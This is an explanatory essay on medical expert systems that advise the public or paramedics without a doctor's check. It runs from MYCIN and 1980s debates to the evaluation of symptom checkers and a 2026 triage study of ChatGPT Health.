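# Medical expert systems for the public and for paramedics, without a doctor's check

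## The question asked in 1984 and the programs it concerned

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice on diagnosis or treatment by applying stored expert knowledge to the facts of a case. Researchers wrote the first ones for doctors, and into the early 1980s a doctor read all their output. Later programs advised the public, nurses or ambulance crews directly. They include websites where users enter their symptoms, software for telephone advice lines and, since the early 2020s, chatbots. People often act on the advice from these programs before any doctor has seen it.

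In *The Creative Computer* (1984), Michie and Johnston expected people to buy knowledge bases at W. H. Smith's, the British newsagent, as easily as magazines. A knowledge base is the part of an expert system that holds the rules, facts or probabilities, separate from the program that reasons with them. Other knowledge bases would be kept on large central computers, and anyone could reach them with a telephone and a television set used as a terminal. Researchers were already imagining terminals in public libraries that would diagnose any health problem for a few coins.

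Michie and Johnston had strong reasons to want some use of medical expert systems, but doubted whether all of it would be good. They argued that developing countries were basically short of trained staff, and that sometimes this had little to do with money. British medical visitors to Saudi Arabia reported that the latest American equipment stood unused because nobody there had the education to use it. A program containing specialists' knowledge would let less skilled people in remote areas make correct diagnoses, and would teach them as they worked. But paramedics would then take over doctors' work and responsibilities, a prospect labelled "Mycin for the Eskimos" in the book. Michie and Johnston expected this to worry qualified practitioners. At the time, doctors checked all the output of medical systems. Michie and Johnston presumed that this would end one day, and asked, "What then if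 (or rather when) the system makes a mistake?" They left the question open, and the book's next paragraph is about doctors who fear a malpractice suit.

The passage describes two kinds of user. The lay user at the library terminal has no medical training and consults a system about their own health or a relative's. The paramedic is a trained health worker who is not a doctor, such as a nurse, a naval corpsman or a clinical officer (a grade that does much of the doctoring in parts of Africa). The two also differ in what they would do without the machine. The library visitor may have a family doctor nearby, while the clinical officer's patient may have no doctor within a day's travel. An error rate that makes a program worse than seeing the family doctor could therefore still leave it better than nothing for the clinical officer.

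### How MYCIN reached its advice

The program Michie and Johnston refer to is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) explains that a laboratory takes one or two days, sometimes longer, to identify an organism. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to choose a drug on partial evidence. Doctors often chose badly, and when an expert panel reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antibiotics and similar drugs in one community hospital, it judged 13 percent of the decisions rational.

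MYCIN has two main parts. The knowledge base holds a few hundred rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude that". The inference engine is the program that applies them, and it works backward from a goal. To find out which organism is responsible, it looks for rules whose conclusion names an organism and tests their conditions. If a condition is unknown, it looks for other rules that would settle it, and if none can, it asks the user. MYCIN therefore never asks about a symptom that no rule mentions.

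*Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) prints one such rule beside a sample session about a 55-year-old man. In simplified form, the rule is that if the patient has a bacterial infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength .7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The expert who supplied the rule attached the .7, a certainty factor on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (known to be true). Users can also say how certain they are of their answers. In the session, the user is sure of the infection and the blood sample but rates the gut as the entry point at only 6 out of 10.

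Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains how the program calculates the certainty of this conclusion. Conditions joined by "and" are together only as certain as the least certain of them, here .6. The program multiplies that by the rule's own certainty of .7, which gives .42. It treats anything at .2 or below as not established, a cut-off the designers chose by trial, so this rule alone is enough to keep *Bacteroides* under consideration. Another rule then selects a drug for *Bacteroides* from a list headed by clindamycin and chloramphenicol, at .99 each, with erythromycin lower at .57.

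The sample session ends with six suspected organisms and two drugs to cover them. For *Bacteroides*, the program recommends clindamycin, 595 milligrams every six hours for 14 days, with a note to evaluate the patient for a form of colitis if diarrhea develops. When the user removes clindamycin from the list, the program recommends chloramphenicol instead, with an instruction to monitor the white cell count.

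MYCIN's certainty factors look like probabilities but aren't, and they largely leave out the base rate, which is the share of people in a group who have the disease before any symptoms or tests are considered. The designers thought this omission did little harm because MYCIN considered many organisms, each unlikely to begin with. It would be harder to defend in a program used in a library, where most visitors are far healthier than a hospital patient with bacteria growing in a blood sample.

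The user can respond to any question by typing "WHY". The program then displays the rule it is working on and the facts already established. A second "WHY" brings up the rule that called for that one. Doctors could use this to see where an inquiry was heading, but it worked less well for learners. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on the project, reports that students found the rules hard to follow because each one compresses several steps of medical reasoning and omits the causes that connect them.

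Some medical programs of the period used methods other than rules. A program at Leeds for acute abdominal pain used probabilities. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe others, such as INTERNIST, that compared the patient with a stored profile of each disease. They scored each finding by how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it suggests that disease and how much it matters clinically. These programs often performed impressively, but they could not explain to a doctor how they had reached a diagnosis.

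### Why the designers put a physician at both ends

In the 1973 grant application for MYCIN, the physician types in the clinical observations and receives the advice. Michie and Johnston write that the program's user could be "a doctor or medical assistant", but neither account describes patients using it themselves.

One reason MYCIN was meant for doctors was that the Stanford group wanted to relieve a shortage of specialists. The program was to stand in for an infectious disease expert when an ordinary doctor could not reach one. Buchanan's *Expert Systems*, a later paper written for NASA, argues in general terms that expertise is scarce and never close enough to the people who need it in a hurry. But the user in its medical example is still a doctor, a rural practitioner who sees too few unusual disorders to recognize them.

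Designing for doctors was also convenient. Computers of the time could not handle free-form English, and the Stanford group got around this because doctors write about infections in a stylized vocabulary and because the program limited the possible replies by asking all the questions. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought casual users would have more trouble with such an interface. The designers also wanted doctors to accept the program, which Davis and colleagues describe as a tool to support the physician's reasoning rather than replace it.

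MYCIN was never used on the wards. The team retired its knowledge base in 1978, although outside experts who did not know whose prescriptions they were reading had rated the program level with Stanford's specialists on written cases. (Later researchers call such a case a vignette, a written description of a patient with an agreed right answer, used as a test.) As late as 1987, Schwartz and colleagues could find few programs, if any, with an active role as consultants to physicians. So Michie and Johnston were describing a small field when they wrote that doctors checked everything. Their best example is Puff, a program built on MYCIN's inference engine that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Doctors there checked every report and signed 85 percent of them unchanged. The figure does not show whether the changes to the rest mattered to any patient.

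### What the doctor's check consisted of

In the narrow sense, the doctor's check is a doctor's review of a system's advice before anyone acts on it. In practice, the doctor using MYCIN did four jobs that are lost without a doctor: collecting the findings correctly, noticing what the program did not ask, judging the advice, and answering for the decision.

An expert system can do nothing until someone has collected the findings, and MYCIN relied entirely on its user for this. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that its dialogue "assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user." The computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted the answer. No doctor would make that entry, but people without medical training, including one of the two authors quoted above, made similar errors through ignorance. A lay user also faces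 subtler problems, such as deciding whether a pain counts as severe or whether a child who will not play is "lethargic", and the program cannot see the child.

In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that MYCIN does reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations." If the user enters that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but most likely the patient would be dead long before that. A physician knows that the diarrhea needs treatment and looks elsewhere for how to do it. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a further part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that MYCIN gives no prognosis either, so the doctor has to work out how the patient is likely to fare and when to send him home. This seems to be the easiest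 job to overlook, because the antibiotic on the screen is a sensible answer to the question the program was built for.

Judging the advice means deciding whether to believe it for a particular patient, which takes knowledge the program does not supply. Striking out clindamycin in the sample session is a small example. Schwartz and colleagues held programs to the standard of a human consultant, who has to give reasons to the doctor in charge of the case, and MYCIN's "WHY" command was meant to provide such reasons. But a justification based on staining results and portals of entry is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether it is sound. Experts disagreed about whether even doctors could judge the advice well enough. When McCarthy asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes for doctors' own microcomputers, some thought so, if someone kept it current with new drugs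 and diseases. It had no information on the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, for example. Others said it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

The last job, answering for the decision, depends less on knowledge than on position. Buchanan and Shortliffe found that clinicians wanted explanations partly because they, not the program, had to take responsibility for acting on its recommendations. The two attributed this to legal liability and professional pride. A paramedic who follows a program still belongs to a service with supervisors and rules, but a lay user has no one to answer for the decision unless the law makes someone responsible.

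### What later systems ask of the user

A doctor using MYCIN wanted the name of an organism and a drug. Most people at a library terminal would first need to know whether to worry. Much of the later software therefore does triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. The recommended course of action, anywhere from staying at home to calling an ambulance, is called the disposition. Under-triage, which is advising less urgent care than the case needs, endangers the patient. Over-triage, which is advising more urgent care than the case needs, mostly wastes the patient's time and money and fills emergency departments that others need.

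The successors to MYCIN divide the four jobs differently, largely because they require different input from the user. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks a lay person about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on seeking care, or both. It usually works from a questionnaire. Its designers choose the questions, so the user need not know what is relevant, but must fit a real complaint into the options on the screen. With telephone protocols, a nurse or trained call handler asks the caller the questions. That person can rephrase them or hear that someone is short of breath, though the script may leave little room to act on it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. The user can type anything, in any order, and the chatbot may ask follow-up questions or go straight to an answer,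 so the lay user has much more need to know which details matter. A chatbot also has no separate set of rules to display. If the user types "why?", it composes a new explanation, which may not match the process that produced the advice.

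## The arguments for and against direct access

Advocates of medical computing in the 1960s argued that computers would ease the shortage of doctors and leave doctors more time for the human side of their work, according to the history *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019). Patients would still see a doctor. Over the next twenty years, other writers extended the argument to medical assistants working with a computer, and then to patients at home.

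### From helping doctors to replacing them

In *Medicine and the computer* (1970), William Schwartz told his fellow doctors that he expected computers to supplement physicians' intellectual work and in some cases largely replace it, affecting both the supply of doctors and the quality of care. He also expected social problems, including legal and psychological ones, which he thought the profession had to consider for the technology to be acceptable. Seventeen years later, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, he and two colleagues revisited his forecast that computers would be a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by 2000. Hardly any programs were advising doctors yet, but they still thought useful help was possible by that date.

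If a machine can do much of the reasoning, the person operating it may not need a doctor's training. Jerrold Maxmen, a physician, drew this conclusion in *The post-physician era* (1976). *A 20–20 Vision* (McConnell, 1983), a lecture to American hospital pharmacists, describes Maxmen's plan to replace the "physician-centered model" of care with a "medic–computer model". Maxmen expected doctors to be obsolete in about fifty years. The computer would diagnose patients and choose their treatment. Health workers he called medics would assist it, and some would train further to deliver babies or set fractures. A few generalists would supervise the programming and be responsible for the medics.

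Maxmen thought patients would accept this gradually. They were already seeing nurse-practitioners, who would increasingly use computers, and doctors would give up whatever a medic and a computer did better. McConnell also expected many people to get care at home, over interactive television or by pressing telephone buttons. Clinics that no longer had to suit doctors would be cheaper to run. So the plan covered both trained workers and lay users, although only the workers had a supervisor.

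### Self-care and independence from professionals

Robert Trappl, who worked on medical computing at the University of Vienna, predicted in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986) that doctors would remain but that their influence, and perhaps their number, would shrink as patients and healthy people ran expert systems on their own computers. He expected this because medical care was becoming more expensive and many people distrusted it. People were already using books to look after themselves, and one of these books had sold 1.5 million copies. McConnell had noticed the same trend in the sales of home pregnancy tests and blood pressure gauges.

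Trappl called the self-care books "inherently stupid" compared with expert systems. A book has to start from one main symptom and cannot take the analysis very far, while a program can choose its next question based on the last answer. The medical programs then on sale for personal computers used a simple question-and-answer format, but he expected them to be totally different in five years. The work needed to build an expert system had already fallen from about 45 person-years to fewer than ten.

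Trappl's choice to compare the program with a book matters. Someone who would otherwise look up "headache" in a paperback may well do better with a mediocre program, and for that person a doctor's error rate is irrelevant. But other people can use the program too, and if it is cheap and convenient, some will use it instead of making an appointment.

In her chapter of Trappl's volume, Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, suggested that the public might come to depend less on human experts, and that reducing the power of doctors, lawyers and teachers "would certainly have advantages." Nurses and general practitioners with a program might also need specialists less, which would change how people saw specialists. This argument would hold even where doctors were plentiful, but it requires that users become more able to decide for themselves. Someone who obeys a program without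 understanding it depends on the program's makers instead, and probably cannot question them in person.

Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, made a narrower case for access. He argued that in a poisoning or another emergency, especially in a remote place, quick access to a specialist's knowledge may save a life. He asked who could object to using an expert system then, but had doubts about more mundane uses. Poisoning suits his argument well because the most important fact, the identity of the poison, is often printed on the bottle. In other emergencies, the user may be frightened and unable to describe what is wrong, and has little time to recover from bad advice.

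### Objections, and what defenders of access can reply

After noting the advantages, Boden warned that replacing professional advice with programs would be dangerous to the extent that the systems in public use were "inadequate - and/or ill-understood." An ill-understood program may give good advice for years, but nobody can tell when it will stop. She had in mind programs that had taken several years to write and whose programmers had since retired or died, so that even computer scientists found them hard to evaluate or alter. If a common drug turns out to be unsafe in pregnancy, for example, someone has to find every rule that leads to the drug and change it without upsetting the others. Schwartz and his colleagues warned that rules which look independent interact, and that whoever writes them has to foresee how.

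Boden's remedy was careful monitoring, with documentation clear enough to show what a program does and how. That would help the people who maintain the program much more than a person at a library terminal, because the expert systems of the time could not fit an explanation to what the user already knew. Users also could not put forward their own conclusion and ask what was wrong with it, as they could with a teacher or a patient doctor.

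A customer in a shop also has to pick the right program. Someone with chest pain does not know whether to buy the knowledge base on heart disease or the one on indigestion. A single program for all of medicine would remove this choice, but Schwartz and his colleagues thought internal medicine alone was too broad to capture in rules, and they reported that new knowledge often interfered with the knowledge already in a program. LLM chatbots have largely solved this problem, since users can ask them about any part of medicine. But Boden's worry about ill-understood systems applies even more to chatbots, because they have no rules to inspect.

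Another objection is that lay users cannot report their findings properly. Defenders of access have a fairly good reply, because patients were answering computers' questions long before MYCIN. *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, a review of this work, traces it to a 1965 study at the University of Wisconsin. The review also points out that doctors often take inadequate histories because they run out of time. A computer doesn't have this time limit, so it can ask every patient the full list of questions.

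However, the reply covers only what a patient can put into words, and a patient cannot examine their own abdomen as a surgeon would. McConnell expected machines to take over some of the examination as well, with interviews that changed course according to the patient's pulse, blood pressure or hesitation before answering. A trained health worker can already supply many of these findings, which is one reason to expect the same program to do better when a nurse uses it than when a patient does.

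Judging the advice is even harder. Rosenberg feared that expert systems would make uncertain knowledge look certain, and he noted that bureaucracies already defended their decisions by citing an "infallible computer." The best answer is probably that patients cannot judge a doctor's advice either. They trust it because someone else has examined and licensed the doctor, and experts could examine a program in the same way.

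Greene and Lea describe developers in the 1960s who struggled to set a standard of accuracy because specialists so often disagreed about the right diagnosis. Trappl reports that evaluators accepted about 80 percent of the diagnostic behavior of four leading medical programs, including MYCIN, and agreed with one another about as often, so by that measure the programs matched the experts. But the figure does not separate harmless differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes, and none of the four programs took its findings from a lay person.

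The last objection is that without a doctor nobody catches an error. Schwartz and his colleagues observed that rule-based programs had done well at jobs like finding faults in telephone lines, partly because people can tolerate a missed fault there more easily than a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient. Defenders can reply that many of a doctor's mistakes go unnoticed, and that correcting one doctor does nothing for the patients of the next, while correcting a central program helps every later user. Until programmers correct it, though, every user with the same complaint gets the same wrong advice. *Medical World News*, which Greene and Lea quote, warned in 1967 that a computer was "capable of generating errors at the same fabulous rate" as correct answers.

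Maxmen's generalists might have found such errors if the medics had told them what happened to their patients. When a shop sells a program on disk to the public, the seller never learns whether the customer recovered. This lack of feedback seems to be the most serious difference between use by medics and use by the public, and improving the program's medical knowledge would not remove it.

### Why a program that works in a hospital can mislead in a shop

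Even a program that reasons well and receives accurate answers can mislead people if its designers developed it on a different population. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of people who have a serious disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of people who do not (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 users in a hospital, where 20 percent have the disease, and 10,000 in a shop, where 0.5 percent do. All the figures are invented.

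| Per 10,000 users | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 45 |
| False alarms | 800 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 4% |
| People with the disease whom the program clears | 200 | 5 |

The program is identical in both places. In the shop, healthy people outnumber the sick by so much that a tenth of the healthy is a far larger group than nine-tenths of the sick. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in a form that shows why:

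odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. In the hospital the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69 percent. In the shop they rise from 1 to 199 to only 9 to 199, or about 4 percent. For its alarms to be correct as often in the shop as in the hospital, with the same sensitivity, the program would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent.

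How much these false alarms matter depends on the program's advice. If it gives a diagnosis and recommends a drug, it is wrong in about 96 of every 100 alarms. If it only advises a visit to the doctor, the alarm is more defensible, because the user's estimated risk has risen from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 23, and many people would want a doctor to look into that. But doctors would then see 1,040 people to find 45 cases, which weakens the argument that the program saves doctors' time.

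The program's reassurance, by contrast, is more reliable in the shop than in the hospital. Among the people it clears, about 1 in 37 has the disease in the hospital and about 1 in 1,800 in the shop. But only 1 in 200 people in the shop has the disease, so telling everybody that they were well would be right 99.5 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the program, and would find no cases. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor way to judge a program for the public.

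The program could ask more questions, much as doctors do to narrow down a diagnosis. If a second piece of evidence is as strong as the first and independent of it, two alarms raise the odds in the shop to 81 to 199, or a probability of 29 percent, and a third raises the probability to 79 percent. But a program that waits for all three alarms finds only 73 percent of the people with the disease, because it misses a tenth of those remaining at each step. Symptoms are also rarely independent. Fever and chills tend to come together, so the two together give the program much less evidence than two independent symptoms would.

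The designers could also adjust the program to the shop's base rate, but in the systems of the 1970s the base rate was often implicit in the knowledge base. Profile-matching programs such as INTERNIST, for example, scored each finding on how often it occurs in a disease and how strongly it suggests the disease. The first score may stay fairly accurate in a new setting, but the second depends on who the patients are. A specialist who has learned on the wards that seven in ten patients with a certain finding have the disease will naturally give that finding a high weight. In the shop, with the figures above, only four in a hundred people with the finding have the disease, and the customer would see no warning of the difference on the screen.

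Sensitivity and specificity can change as well. Hospital patients tend to have advanced disease with marked symptoms, while a customer in a shop may have early disease with faint symptoms, which a program developed on hospital cases is more likely to miss. Schwartz and his colleagues found that the matching programs had trouble with such variation in severity. Specificity could be higher in the shop, because hospital patients without the disease often have something else that resembles it, which makes false alarms more likely in hospital. It could also be lower, because the shop's customers bring minor complaints that hospital specialists rarely see and may never have put into the knowledge base.

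A program for the public is still possible, but its designers need figures from the public, which are hard to get before anyone has used the program. The users will not be a random sample of the neighborhood, because worried people are more likely to use it. A general practitioner's records would be a better starting point than a hospital's, although people who see a doctor are also a selected group.

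### What the user would have had instead

A year after Michie and Johnston's book appeared, Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985) asked in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* when it is appropriate to use a medical program and who should use it. The answers depend on what care patients would otherwise get, as well as on the program's error rate. In another invented example, a doctor treats 90 out of 100 patients correctly, a health worker with a program 75, and the same worker without it 60. The program leads to 15 more patients getting the right treatment where there was never a doctor, but 15 more get the wrong treatment where the worker and the program replace one.

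The program makes the same mistakes in both places. The worker and the program got 25 patients wrong, and whether the program should stay depends on how many of them would have fared better without it. Readers could not tell that from newspaper stories about the 25, even if every story were true.

Real services usually fall between these extremes. With the figures above, the gains and losses cancel out when half the patients would otherwise have seen a doctor. If a third would have, the program gains 5 patients in every 100, and if two-thirds would have, it loses 5. So a program can do good in a rural district and harm in the nearest city. The balance can also shift if a health ministry sees the program working and decides not to post a doctor to the district, because the program then replaces the doctor who would have come.

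When doctors are scarce, a worker with the program can treat more patients correctly than a more skilled doctor. Suppose the doctor has time for only 50 of the 100 patients and the others get no effective care. The doctor then treats 45 correctly, while the worker, who has time for everyone, treats 75 correctly. Advocates who argued from scarcity had something like this in mind. It would be better still for the worker to see everyone and send the hardest cases to the doctor, if the program can identify them.

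A count of correct treatments doesn't show how many new errors a program causes or how serious each error is. A net gain of 15 might mean that the program corrected 15 of the worker's errors, or that it corrected 20 and led the worker to replace 5 correct treatments with wrong ones. A program that improves the treatment of 15 sore throats but misses one case of meningitis has probably done harm.

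The comparison is harder for lay users because they would otherwise do such different things. One would see the family doctor the next morning, another would ask a pharmacist or read Trappl's paperback, and a third would wait for the pain to go away. The figures for a health worker do not cover any of these people.

### The evidence each argument needs

Testing the argument from scarcity requires a trial in places that lack doctors, comparing patient outcomes between health workers who use the program and similar workers who do not. A comparison with specialists would show how far the program falls short of the best care, which is useful to know but does not show whether the program helps patients who have no doctor. A service intended to replace doctors must be compared with the doctors its patients would otherwise have seen.

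To show that direct access saves money, its advocates would have to follow users after the consultation and count the appointments and tests that the program led to, as well as those it avoided. Supporting Boden's hope for less dependence would require evidence that people make better decisions for themselves with the program than with a book, a friend or nothing. Users' satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions, since people can also be satisfied with a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

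To test whether lay people can report findings, researchers have to let them describe their own complaints. If a doctor enters the symptoms instead, the test doesn't measure that ability. To test whether users can judge advice, researchers have to let the program be wrong some of the time and see who notices. This is safe with an acted case but hard to justify with a real one.

Because of the base-rate problem, a study should cover everyone who uses the program in its real setting, including those it sends home. If researchers pick the cases, they also set the base rate, and when half the test patients are seriously ill, the program's alarms will look far more reliable than they would be in a shop. People who were wrongly reassured are the hardest to find, because they may not come back or may go to a hospital where the staff don't know about the program. Researchers have to contact them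 or trace them through medical records to learn how often the program misses a serious illness.

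## Tests on written cases with no patient present

Following up everyone who uses a program is slow and expensive, and few of those users will have an emergency. Most researchers have therefore begun with written cases (vignettes). They can include as many emergencies as they like, test several programs on exactly the same cases, and avoid harming anyone with wrong advice.

### How a vignette test works

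The paper *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the procedure that most studies of symptom checkers have followed since 2015. Researchers collect written cases, some of them from medical textbooks. Two doctors separately decide what each patient should do, then discuss the cases where they disagree. Another person types the cases into the program, and the researchers count how often its advice matches the doctors' answer.

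A single count of correct answers does not show which kinds of errors a program makes. Suppose that of 45 cases, 15 need emergency care, 15 an ordinary appointment and 15 only self-care. A program that sends everyone to the emergency department gets a third of the cases right, and so does a program that tells everyone to stay at home, but only the second leaves 15 emergencies untreated. Researchers therefore have to count under-triage and over-triage separately. They also have to report how many cases they used at each level of urgency, because a program cannot over-triage someone who needs an ambulance or under-triage someone who needs no care.

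### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

Specialists often disagree about the right antibiotic, so in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had experts rate prescriptions instead of fixing one answer in advance. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries.

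The team added the treatment each patient had received, shuffled the ten prescriptions and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions. These evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty specialists and 30 percent for the student. The highest-rated faculty specialist scored 62.5 percent.

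No prescriber could have satisfied all the evaluators, so the winning score of 65 percent is better than it sounds. In one case, MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four would have added a second drug, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

The team also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism the laboratory later identified. MYCIN's prescriptions would have worked in all ten cases, as would those of three faculty members, including the one the evaluators rated lowest, at 42.5 percent. Expert approval is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a treatment would work.

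Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they are fair evidence that it was about as good at this task. The task began after doctors had examined the patients, ordered the tests and written everything down.

### The 2015 audit of symptom checkers

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free symptom checkers for the public on 45 written cases. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 called for an ordinary appointment and 15 were suited to self-care. The programs put the correct diagnosis first in 34 percent of evaluations and in their top 20 in 58 percent.

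The programs' triage advice was right 57 percent of the time. It was right in 80 percent of emergencies, 55 percent of cases that needed an appointment and 33 percent of self-care cases. The programs therefore tended to be cautious, but they still rated a fifth of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. The worst program gave appropriate advice in 33 percent of its evaluations and the best in 78 percent.

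The overall figure also depends on the test cases being split equally among the three levels of urgency. Suppose that among real users 5 percent had an emergency, 35 percent needed an appointment and 60 percent could look after themselves. If the programs were as accurate at each level as they were in the test, they would be right only 43 percent of the time, mostly because they would send so many people in the last group to the doctor.

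Doctors did much better than symptom checkers on diagnosis. According to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, the same research group gave 43 vignettes to physicians, who put the correct diagnosis first 72 percent of the time. But many people would otherwise decide without a doctor. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which lay people's own triage was right 47 to 62 percent of the time. The average symptom checker in 2015 did about as well, so it may have added little for people who would otherwise have relied on their own judgment.

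In *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, an editorial on the audit, Wyatt (2015) suggested that doctors might recommend such programs to people on a plane or an oil rig. He thought few doctors would want politicians to treat the programs as a cheaper replacement for out-of-hours care.

A good program can do much better than the average. The symptom checker tested in the study of adverse events was accurate in 91 percent of the vignettes, which were built from real cases reported to the authorities because the original triage was wrong. But programs are difficult to compare because they do not all accept the same patients or offer the same advice. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, which repeated the 2015 audit five years later with 22 apps, obtained only 796 of a possible 990 triage results. Most of the apps could not handle every case, and five could only tell emergencies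 from everything else.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52 percent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), describes a test using 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests.

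The team gave the chatbot each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions covered every combination of four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

Three doctors on the team decided how urgently the patient in each vignette needed care, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency. The table covers the other half, which had a single right answer.

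| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | n/a | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | n/a |

In the top row, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95 percent of the vignettes without test results and 34 percent of those with them. People at home rarely have test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to their situation. But the row covers only four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Many people would want a doctor to look into the bleeding, but the count treats advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks as an error, just like advice to go to the emergency department.

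The 52 percent error rate in the bottom row drew the most attention. It comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin, for the other five.

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, and using an inhaler four times has only partly helped. In the version with findings, the patient's oxygen is low, blood carbon dioxide is high, and the fastest breath out is well below the patient's personal best. Together these findings point to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences." In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy described an answer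 about asthma in which the chatbot noted signs that the patient's breathing was beginning to fail, yet recommended holding off on emergency care.

In the ketoacidosis case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is thirsty and slightly nauseous, and the blood tests meet the formal criteria for the condition. In one wrong response, the chatbot called the pattern "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The diagnosis was right, but even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. Oddly, all five errors came from the version with blood tests. Given the symptoms alone, the chatbot recommended the emergency department all 16 times.

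Later in January, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the rate of under-triage from 52 to 17 percent, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The 52 percent figure is better evidence of a weakness with emergencies that are still developing than of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. One of the journal's reviewers also said, in published comments, that the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly changed the advice.

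Playing down the symptoms changed the recommended urgency only in the borderline cases, where the share of responses in which it shifted rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Of the 40 shifts in the borderline cases, 21 were toward less urgent care. At most three of those can have fallen below what the doctors accepted, because the borderline cases produced only three under-triaged responses in total. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common when someone played down the symptoms, but the difference could easily be chance. The study found no significant effect of race or gender, although there were too few errors to rule one out.

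The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line message to users who described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the message appeared all 16 times when the vignette contained only symptoms, and never when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs. The study's senior author told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk," but the full results look more erratic than inverted. Across seven scenarios, the message appeared in 17 percent of responses when the person had identified a method and in 20 percent when the person had not, both very low rates for a basic safeguard.

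### What the answer format contributed

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics, an American trade magazine, that the company had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while safety work continued.

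The test ruled out such a conversation. Its standard message told the chatbot to use only the information given, choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a percentage. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

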